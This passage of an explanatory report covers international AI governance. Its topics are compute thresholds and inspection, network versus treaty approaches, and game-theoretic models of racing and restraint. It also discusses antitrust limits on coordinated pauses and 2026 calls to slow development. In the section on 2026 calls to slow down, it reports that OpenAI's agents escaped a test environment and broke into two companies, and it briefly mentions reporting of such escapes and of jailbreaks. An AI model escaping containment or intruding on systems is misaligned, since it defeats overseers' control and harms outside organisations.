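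The real decline could be faster or slower. The estimate is an average of past progress, and one invention, the "transformer" design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Faster chips would further reduce the number needed.

Negotiators could lower the limit as methods improve. Miotti and Wasil proposed reviewing it at a yearly meeting in Geneva. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body change the limit immediately in an emergency. The change would last 30 days unless the council extended it. But each reduction would require inspectors to find smaller sites, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other checks do.

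MIRI would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanism for checking compliance with such a rule. Checking would be easier for governments now because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and few people can advance the frontier. But as AI takes over more of the research, watching those people will reveal less. Scher and colleagues also concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

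A pause in AI development can weaken even if algorithms do not improve, because countries may continue to install chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. At the start, a rival that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, leaving the leader less time to discover the cheating and respond. Both sides would have to spend more on monitoring, and after about 19 months the cost would exceed what the pause was worth to at least one of them. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months.

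These numbers are illustrative, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and also assumes how much each country values winning and safety. They still raise a problem for Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a five-year pause between the United States and China from 2035. A cap on chip production, which MIRI's draft allows, would give both countries more time.

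### Secrets, copies and small models

Foreign inspectors in a data centre could learn military secrets or the design of a company's best model. Gan's model leaves out this risk because it counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Supporters of inspection would limit what inspectors see. MIRI's draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices and allows more automated checks at sensitive sites. Baker and colleagues would check only projects that use thousands of chips for months. This would protect smaller users but miss the 129-chip project.

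*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that nuclear inspectors can measure physical signs such as the neutrons a warhead emits, but no comparable instrument can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Baker and colleagues agree that proving a model stayed under a compute limit does not prove that the limit makes anyone safer.

In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) doubts that controls on computing power, data and code can work, because people can create, steal or copy them. Strict bans might also drive development underground, as Prohibition did with alcohol in the United States. Bayer would instead regulate the interfaces through which other software uses advanced models, and cut off users who break the rules. But someone with a stolen copy of a model could run it on private computers without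 using a regulated interface.

MIRI answers that chips are harder to copy than files. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot recall models that are already public, so their draft limits further training of those models to 10²³ operations. This limit would be hard to enforce because, at the chip speed they estimate, 16 H100s could exceed it in about 73 days, and owners would not have to register those chips.

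A similar problem would arise if ordinary computers became powerful enough to train smaller models that were dangerous. Scher and colleagues would rely on the research restrictions to prevent this. They do not propose monitoring home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

The draft also assumes that running existing models is not dangerous. Scher and colleagues made that judgement in August 2025, and leading companies now use AI for a growing share of their research. If a model can do substantial AI research, a treaty would have to control how people use it as well as how they train its successors. Scher and colleagues warn that controls on use would be more invasive, and do not know how difficult the monitoring would be.

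## Why might networks govern AI better than a treaty?

A treaty to limit frontier AI would need an agreement that governments have not reached and inspections that a determined state could still evade. Supporters of networks argue that regulators, companies and experts can govern much of AI without waiting for either. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make the fullest version of this case in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a paper for two think tanks, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. Their case has four premises:

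- AI changes faster than states can negotiate and ratify treaties.
- Companies hold most of the knowledge about advanced models and control access to them.
- If many bodies work in parallel, the others can carry on when one fails, and governments can compare their methods.
- Small groups of like-minded countries can act while the great powers disagree.

Kerry and colleagues do not reject every treaty. They count the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act as parts of the existing network, and they want the UN to help poorer countries get access to AI. They object to a single global authority, such as an AI version of the IAEA, because they consider it premature. Meta and Microsoft give money to Brookings and the Brussels centre, and Google gives money to the centre. According to the paper's disclosure, donations did not influence the findings, but the donors could benefit if governments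 put off binding rules.

### From a G7 study to a reporting scheme

The paper's main example began in 2016, when Japan proposed that the G7's digital ministers study "networked AI". The OECD took over the work and adopted a set of AI principles in 2019. Forty-four countries signed up, including some outside the OECD, and the G20 based a declaration on the principles.

Japan held the G7 presidency again in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and launched the Hiroshima Process. The promises that AI companies made to the White House that July became the basis for the Hiroshima code of conduct in October. Another 49 governments later joined a "Friends Group" that supports it. The OECD tested a draft of its reporting scheme for the code with 20 organisations from ten countries before opening the scheme in 2025, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence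 process*.

This history supports the claim that separate bodies can build on one another's work without a central authority. It is weaker evidence that companies became more careful. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, organisations published 25 reports in 2025 and submitted 31 between June and September 2026, after the OECD simplified the form and added questions about AI agents. The reports are unaudited, and CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that being on the OECD's list of participants is not an endorsement.

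It is also uncertain whether the leading developers will take part. The OECD (2026) announced in May that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new form. They include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as the Paris transport operator and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google pledged to take part in the first round but are not on the new list. They may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time.

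### Can treaties keep up with AI?

Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, governments and companies had produced the White House commitments, the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration. By contrast, *Should the UN govern global AI?* (2024), by Kerry's group, describes setting up bodies like the IAEA as "the work of decades". Some treaties have been quicker than that, and some voluntary agreements have also been slow.

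| Agreement | Time to agree the text | Time from text to effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| START, US–Soviet nuclear treaty, 1991 | 9 years, with breaks | Ratification came later | More than 9 years |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 3 years | 8 years | 11 years |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | About 1 year | 2 years | About 3 years |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | No agreed rules after 13 years | Unknown | Unknown |
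| OECD AI principles, 2019 | About 3 years | No ratification needed | About 3 years |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | 5 months | No ratification needed; first company reports due after 18 months | 5 months, or 23 months to the first reports |

The START figure comes from If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and the Kyoto figures come from *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020). That paper also gives an example of how having more parties slows negotiations. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%, while in the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38%.

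The states that banned cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, moved faster because they changed the procedure. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) explains that these states committed to a shared goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, and allowed voting so that no single government could block the text.

Ratification times vary widely. Dates in Bennett's *Evolution of Treaties* (2025) show that the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests took effect about two months after states adopted it. The comprehensive ban of 1996 is still not in force, because every state with nuclear weapons would have to ratify it. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examined why states fail to ratify arms agreements they have signed. Across 128 agreements, it found no statistically significant link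 between failure to ratify and either the strictness of verification or whether a treaty had two parties or many. The researchers suspect domestic politics, which their data could not test. If they are right, negotiators who weaken an AI treaty to speed up ratification may gain little.

The table also leaves out the work done before formal talks. Bennett interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and concluded that most arms treaties take decades to develop, because officials often prepare definitions and inspection methods long before a deal is politically possible. Governments could start the same work for AI now and save time later. But Bennett also found that treaties fail more often when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to separate, as they are with AI.

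How much a delay matters depends on the kind of rule. At the rate of progress assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, training the same model would take 27 times less computation after three years of negotiation, and about 177,000 times less after the eleven years that the Kyoto Protocol took. A numerical limit on training set at the start of negotiations would be useless by then. A ban on letting AI control nuclear weapons would not go out of date in this way.

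Negotiators can also make a treaty's technical parts easier to change. Under *Article XIV* of the draft treaty against superintelligence from *If Anyone Builds It*, every party must accept an amendment to the main text before it is adopted. But if the treaty's executive council recommends a lesser change, it counts as approved unless a state rejects it within 90 days. The computation needed for a given model would fall by about a quarter in that time, so inspectors could roughly keep up, although a single government could still block the change.

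Expiry dates are another way to avoid outdated rules. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that START had a 15-year limit, after which the parties could agree to five-year extensions. Cihon and colleagues say that such clauses and periodic renegotiation have often worked. But they help only once a treaty exists, so the long wait for a first agreement remains a better argument for starting with voluntary measures than the risk of outdated rules.

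### Can governments hire or compel expertise?

Frontier developers know more about their models than anyone else, yet even they were surprised by how well language models learned to write code. Kerry and colleagues conclude that governments need close and continuous contact with industry. This gap in knowledge can also slow a treaty down, since negotiations on new technologies tend to drag on when industry knows much more than states do, according to Cihon and colleagues.

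Governments can hire some of the expertise they lack. The American testing centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had apparently missed. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore has helped to create a market for testing. Singapore matches companies with outside testers who look for specific problems, such as discrimination in hiring or chatbots that make things up. So many companies took part that it added an accreditation programme for the testers, and it took both steps without a new law.

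Access is harder to obtain than skill, because a company can refuse to share an unreleased model or a record of internal failures. A legislature can require the company to share them, and a treaty could oblige many legislatures to impose that requirement. Companies' control over information is therefore an argument for legal powers as well as for partnership. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants called disclosure the foundation of voluntary schemes and cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a reminder of how much those schemes depend on companies continuing to share information.

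The shortage of experts is also a reason to centralise. Cihon and colleagues point out that separate organisations each have to recruit machine-learning specialists, whereas a central body could pool them. Companies can also choose which organisations they help. In 2020, leading firms had joined the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority.

Engineers at an AI company can tell a regulator how to test a model for biological dangers. But how much danger the public should accept is a political decision, and technical knowledge gives a company no special right to make it. Companies' expertise justifies consulting them closely, but it does not show that they should have a vote.

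### Are many bodies better than one?

Kerry and colleagues compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. They accept that separate bodies will duplicate some work, but think this duplication creates "natural experiments" in which some methods succeed and others fail.

The Global Partnership on AI shows both sides of the argument, because one country blocked the original proposal but the idea survived when its supporters took it to another forum. Canada and France proposed an international scientific panel on AI in 2018. The United States blocked it at the G7 the following year, and its supporters took the idea to the OECD. The Partnership began work in 2020 with 15 members and grew to 29 before joining forces with the OECD in 2024.

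Governments and companies can engage in forum shopping, choosing the organisation most likely to give them the result they want. Cihon and colleagues found that this can help or harm. Campaigners frustrated by slow talks on landmines took the issue to a new forum and won a ban. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN agency to another and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the protests of developing countries. Powerful states are usually best at forum shopping because they have the resources to take part in every forum.

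Separate bodies can also contradict one another. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment correcting this. A central body can prevent such conflicts and have more influence. The WTO's rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching them.

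A central body takes time to create and may be hard to reform, as the International Labour Organization found in the 1990s. It also gives lobbyists a single target, and its failure could discredit later attempts. Cihon and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the body's design, and that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. They advise governments to watch whether the separate AI bodies contradict one another, coordinate their work and fill gaps in the rules.

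Since then, the number of rules and standards has grown quickly. Tanner and colleagues describe a scheme that sorts AI policies by how abstract or specific they are. It had eight layers in 2020 and 15 by 2025. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and reports that companies are unsure which to follow. Google's charitable arm funded the study, but participants in the Brookings discussion described a similar problem. Some said that small organisations bear most of the burden of reconciling overlapping rules, which leaves them less time to improve their practices.

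The networks also coordinate to some extent. The OECD's merger with the Global Partnership reduced duplication, and experts have proposed guides that would show a company when following one standard largely satisfies another. The most serious gap is still that no network has set a test result at which every developer must hold a model back.

Natural experiments teach governments little unless someone measures the results of each policy in the same way. The safety institutes did this in their joint tests, but most policy comparisons are weaker. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) examines 327 documents from the G20, the African Union and two Asian and Pacific groups. All four pursued similar aims by different means. To reduce bias, for example, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum favoured supervised trials of new rules, while the African Union wanted data that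 represented Africans better. The documents show what these organisations intended, but not whether either method reduced bias.

Parallel bodies also offer less protection if they all depend on the same few companies or governments. The White House has asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute. If it extended that request to every foreign institute, it could cut them all off at once.

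### What can small groups do?

The G7 is small and rich, but its members include many of the countries where AI is advancing fastest. They have authority over most of the leading companies and agree on enough to act. Kerry and colleagues expect less from the UN, where any deal has to suit both the United States and China. Recent arms control history offers some support for this view. Wan and colleagues counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

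However, small groups can make treaties as well as voluntary agreements. The cluster munitions convention gained 111 signatories without the United States, Russia or China, although Russia and Ukraine have since used the weapons. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed favour treaties between only two states as more achievable in the short term. A government that prefers small groups would still have to decide whether its group should make binding rules.

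Negotiators of a treaty would also have to decide how many members to seek. Cihon and colleagues describe a choice between an agreement that requires little of many members and one that requires a lot of a few. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement reduced its legal obligations so that the American president could join without a Senate vote, and the United States still left later. A small group can avoid this compromise, but only while its members agree. The United States helped found the network of safety institutes but sat out its third joint test eight months later.

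The larger problem is the countries that don't take part. Kerry and colleagues accept that no broad consensus on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree, and the same could be true of the most dangerous civilian models. If every G7 country withheld a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a Chinese company could still release an equivalent one for anyone to download.

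Rivals can sometimes cooperate on technical work before they agree on limits. During the Cold War, American and Soviet experts worked together in the Joint Verification Experiment to test ways of checking nuclear agreements. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), this work helped later arms control. A small technical group that included China could do similar work on AI, although it would not be the like-minded group that supporters of the G7 have in mind.

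### Which tasks suit a network?

All four premises apply well to test methods. Evaluators have to revise their tests as models improve, and they need developers' technical help. Several institutes can try the same test and compare results, and a better method is useful even if some countries ignore it. *A Call for Modular Multistakeholder AI Governance* (Riley and Bommelaer de Leusse, 2025) proposes international benchmarks that each country could build into its own laws, much as many countries use shared accounting standards. National regulators would keep the power to enforce them.

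Incident reporting also suits a network. Warnings about new jailbreaks are useful even if only a few firms share them, but learning from many reports requires everyone to use the same definitions. If one company reported every attempt by a model to escape its test environment and another reported only successful escapes, their totals wouldn't show which company had the bigger problem. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise wanted common terms that separate near misses from failures. A network can write those definitions quickly, but a company may still keep an embarrassing failure to itself if no law requires a report.

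Riley and Bommelaer de Leusse also want global bodies to check AI systems before companies sell them. The case for networks is weaker here, because companies can refuse the access that checkers would need, and a developer outside the arrangement could release its model unchecked. The case is weakest for a limit on how powerful a model anyone may train, because a single developer that ignored the limit could create the danger that the others had held back to avoid.

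## When does restraint need binding enforcement?

If one developer can undo everyone else's restraint, it matters whether any developer would want to. Supporters of a treaty think several would, because a company that holds back a powerful model loses money and market position, and a promise without a penalty does not change that. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, makes this argument precise and shows when promises are enough.

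### Why both developers race

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to race ahead with a dangerous new model or hold back until they can make it safe. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing gives A one more point whatever B does, so it "dominates" holding back. B faces the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

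A promise to hold back does not help here. If A believes B's promise, A still gains a point by breaking its own.

With more players, the temptation is to free-ride. Suppose that when one of ten developers holds back, each of the ten gains 1 point because a disaster becomes less likely, but the one holding back loses 4. If all ten hold back, each gains 10 points and loses 4, for a net gain of 6. A developer that races while the other nine hold back gains 9 and loses nothing.

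A smaller group can still benefit from restraint. If only five of the ten hold back, each gains 5 points and loses 4, so they are slightly better off than if everyone raced, even though the five free-riders do much better. This supports agreements among a few willing countries. But the benefit depends on each developer's restraint making the world a little safer by itself. If one reckless developer can cause the whole disaster, the five may each lose 4 points and gain almost nothing.

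### How large must a penalty be?

Now suppose a developer caught racing faces a penalty F, and inspectors detect racing with probability p. The expected penalty for racing is then pF. Racing against a developer that holds back is worth 4 − pF, compared with 3 for holding back. Racing against another racer is worth 1 − pF, compared with 0 for holding back. In both cases, the two choices are equally good when pF = 1, and holding back is better when pF is greater than 1.

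| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that works |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 points |
| 50% | 2 points |
| 10% | 10 points |
| 1% | 100 points |

Harsh punishment therefore has to offset poor inspection. At a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must be two and a half times the largest prize in the game. The threat must also be believable. If inspectors detect half of all violations but governments punish only one in five of those, the chance of punishment is again 10%.

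False accusations also weaken a penalty, because they punish developers that held back. If inspectors detect violations with probability p and wrongly accuse an honest developer with probability q, (p − q) × F must reach 1, where F is the penalty. With 50% detection, a 10% rate of false accusations raises the necessary penalty from 2 points to 2.5.

This arithmetic applies to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, much as some bank supervisors work alongside bank staff. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators raise p, but if F is zero, the product is still zero. A company that evaluators expose might still lose customers or staff, but nobody sets the size of that informal penalty in advance.

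### Can repeated play replace a penalty?

Developers do not make this choice only once, since they train new models all the time. Suppose each holds back as long as the other does, but races in every later round if the other ever races. Let d be the value of the next round compared with the present one. A developer that always holds back gets:

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − d)

A developer that races now gets 4 once and 1 in every later round:

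4 + d + d² + … = 4 + d ÷ (1 − d)

Holding back is worth at least as much as racing when d, the value of the next round relative to this one, is one third or more. If the next round is worth half as much as this one, holding back is worth 6 and racing 5. If it is worth only a fifth as much, holding back is worth 3.75 and racing 4.25. So patient rivals can restrain each other without a treaty or a penalty.

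The rivals need to notice cheating quickly. If a developer can race for two rounds before its rival finds out, d must be at least 0.58 rather than 0.33. The rivals must also not know which round is the last. In a known last round, neither can lose future cooperation by racing, so both race. Since both expect that, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

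AI may be a poor fit for this solution because one developer could gain a permanent lead. A developer might value the next round at 90% of this one but see only a 30% chance that the contest will still be open by then. Its d would be 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which is too low for restraint. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If a lead can help a developer pull further ahead in this way, developers have less reason to care about later rounds.

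### When is trust enough?

The original game becomes a stag hunt if a developer that races alone gets 2 instead of 4 and the other payoffs stay the same. A then does better by holding back if B holds back (3 rather than 2), but still does better by racing if B races (1 rather than 0). The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

A's choice depends on q, now the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is worth 3q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so holding back is at least as good when q is one half or more. Two developers that trust each other this much can hold back without a penalty for racing. If they trust each other less, they will race, even though both would be better off if both held back.

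Shared information can solve a stag hunt. Test results might convince both developers that racing is dangerous, and visits by outside evaluators might convince each that the other has stopped. Networks of institutes and companies can provide both. But each developer needs more trust in the other as the payoff from racing alone rises. If that payoff is 2.5, A must be two-thirds sure that B will hold back, and if it is 2.9, A must be about 91% sure.

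### Which game does AI resemble?

The usual answer is that restraint needs binding enforcement when the parties face a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position in July that way. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes earlier work by the philosopher Amanda Askell and others, who call the race a collective action problem in which each developer believes it gains by defecting. Felstead adds that each company may think it is more careful than its rivals and so conclude that it should keep going. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no developer paused.

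The case for treating AI development as a stag hunt is that a company that loses control of its own model may gain little from having built it first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver gains nothing by reaching the edge first. Anyone who holds this view, and believes that rivals hold it too, should expect information to bring about much of the restraint.

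Felstead quotes Anthropic's research institute as expecting to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". This fits a stag hunt, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even if its rivals verifiably paused. But Anthropic gave up nothing by making the statement, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe that it would pause if they did.

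Amodei also argues that competition can reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became much more interested in those practices. If so, competition for staff lowers the reward for racing. However, the evidence is his own account, and he accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

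Analysts also disagree about how bad it would be to fall behind. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. Someone with that fear would score holding back while a rival races much lower than the 0 in the table. If the score is −10, a developer in the stag hunt must be about 92% sure, rather than 50%, that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Two American companies might reach that level of trust while the American and Chinese governments might not, even if all four fear an uncontrolled model equally. Amodei's second essay notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline cannot confirm that either side has stopped training.

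Some people think neither game describes the situation. President Trump said that slowing down would give China an advantage, and he dismissed the danger. If he is right, both countries do better by racing than by holding back, and there is no problem for a treaty to solve.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. A week later, employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early August the statement had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026).

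The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as a prisoner's dilemma would predict (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They were asking for the ability to slow down later, so their employers could agree without giving anything up. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

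Amodei went further on 12 September and called for slower progress now. He cited the speed of recent advances and the break-in at Hugging Face, and argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which was the only one it could take alone.

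The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed too, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips developers need to race, had argued against slowing down two days earlier.

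Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, but Elon Musk replied only, "Dario is right." *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) points out that this reply committed Musk to nothing. Two days later, Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy". The companies had asked the government to make restraint possible, and Trump refused, though he signed the voluntary accord before the end of the month.

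### What Anthropic's delay achieved

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

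Anthropic postponed one training run, but the forecasters at the AI Futures Project doubt that this slowed AI much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff and models could keep improving the methods for the next run.

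Lifland's group also modelled waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop better ones. Anthropic says it will try a 14-day wait. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Median delay until AI can do all AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
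| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges, and the longer wait assumes the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Häggström considers 14 days so inadequate that he can hardly find words for it.

A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would never hold back alone, but Anthropic did. One explanation is that the delay set it back by less than six weeks, since research continued. Anthropic may also have gained from the delay, because better security protects its model from thieves, a benefit that Lifland's estimate of two to three days does not include. The delay therefore shows that a company will accept some restraint without the threat of a penalty, but the argument for a treaty concerns restraint that would make a company lose its lead.

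### May rivals legally agree to slow down?

Companies might try to escape the dilemma by writing their own penalties into a contract. This is risky under American antitrust law because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including most agreements between rivals to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as one of these.

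The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, and high if they all sign a contract to pause. Separate contracts with a shared auditor carry a risk in between, because one company's failed test would still halt another company's product.

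Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties would make a pause more effective by discouraging cheating, but they would also help a plaintiff by providing evidence of an agreement between competitors. Courts may not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in California on 18 September. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that public statements by the companies' leaders on 12 September formed an illegal agreement that would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The case raises the question of how far rivals can encourage one another before a court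 finds an agreement. The leaders had endorsed a general idea without publicly setting a date or a limit.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that some companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the leading companies want to keep smaller rivals out.

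Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because a pause among today's leading companies could protect their profits as well as reduce the risk.

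Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by a business lobby, opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed official guidance. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. A favourable letter would not bind state attorneys general, who could still sue. The lawyer Evan Miller believes existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than is often assumed in the debate (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*), though this is easier to accept for shared tests than for a shared pause.

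Felstead argues that a law requiring every developer to stop at a set threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. A treaty would do the same wherever governments wrote it into national law. Antitrust law strengthens the case for binding rules, since private companies can promise restraint but may be unable to enforce it on one another.

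### Who would enforce a treaty?

No world government can punish a state for breaking a treaty the way a national government can fine a company or take away its licence, so the parties have to punish violators themselves. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so a government may prefer to overlook a violation. To the extent that its parties must enforce it themselves, a treaty relies, like repeated promises, on each party's belief that the others will respond to a violation.

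A treaty can still strengthen that mechanism by defining violations in advance and giving inspectors a right of entry, which makes cheating more likely to be detected and lets others react sooner. But national law is enough for a race between companies in one country, so the special case for a treaty concerns races between countries.

A treaty that leaves out a major power could make the AI race worse. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown lets "the least cautious actors catch up". The seriousness of this risk depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A two-month delay might fit within that lead, so the United States could impose one without China.

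Lifland believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, longer than any such lead would last. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seems determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it can without losing. This strategy treats the situation as a stag hunt, but lets the United States change course if China turns out to be playing a prisoner's dilemma. The United States would give up part of its lead to find out which game China is playing.

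Enforcement could also lead to war. MIRI's draft treaty allows force as a last resort, and as long as inspectors cannot rule out hidden data centres, an innocent state might be unable to prove its innocence. There would also be a risk of war without a treaty, since Lifland's fallback includes efforts to slow China down, which China might also treat as hostile. Good inspections reduce the risk from enforcement because they allow milder penalties to deter cheating. If the chance of detection is 90%, the penalty only has to be slightly larger than the gain from cheating, and losing access to advanced chips might be enough. If the chance is 1%, governments would have to threaten something far worse.

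## Who gets a say under each approach?

Even a rule with inspections and penalties can be made without the involvement of most of the people it affects. They might accept it because someone representing them helped write it, which political scientists call input legitimacy, or because it serves their interests regardless of who wrote it, which they call output legitimacy. A rule can have one without the other. For example, if four companies consulted no one else but agreed on a test that protected everyone from an AI-assisted biological attack, the test would have only output legitimacy. A declaration that all 193 UN members voted for would have only input legitimacy if it protected nobody.

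Supporters of multi-stakeholder governance say it gives a voice to people governments overlook. Supporters of treaties answer that a government represents a whole population, at least in principle, whereas nobody elects a company or a campaign group.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Since 2023, governments have held four large AI summits to which they also invited companies, academics and campaigners. The host has usually chosen the guests and set the agenda.

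| Summit | Host | Governments | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | UK | 28 countries and the EU signed the declaration | 40 industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society bodies |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and UK | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement | Hosts invited selected company leaders to the leaders' session |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | Participants came from over 100 countries | More than 700 people and groups joined five working groups |
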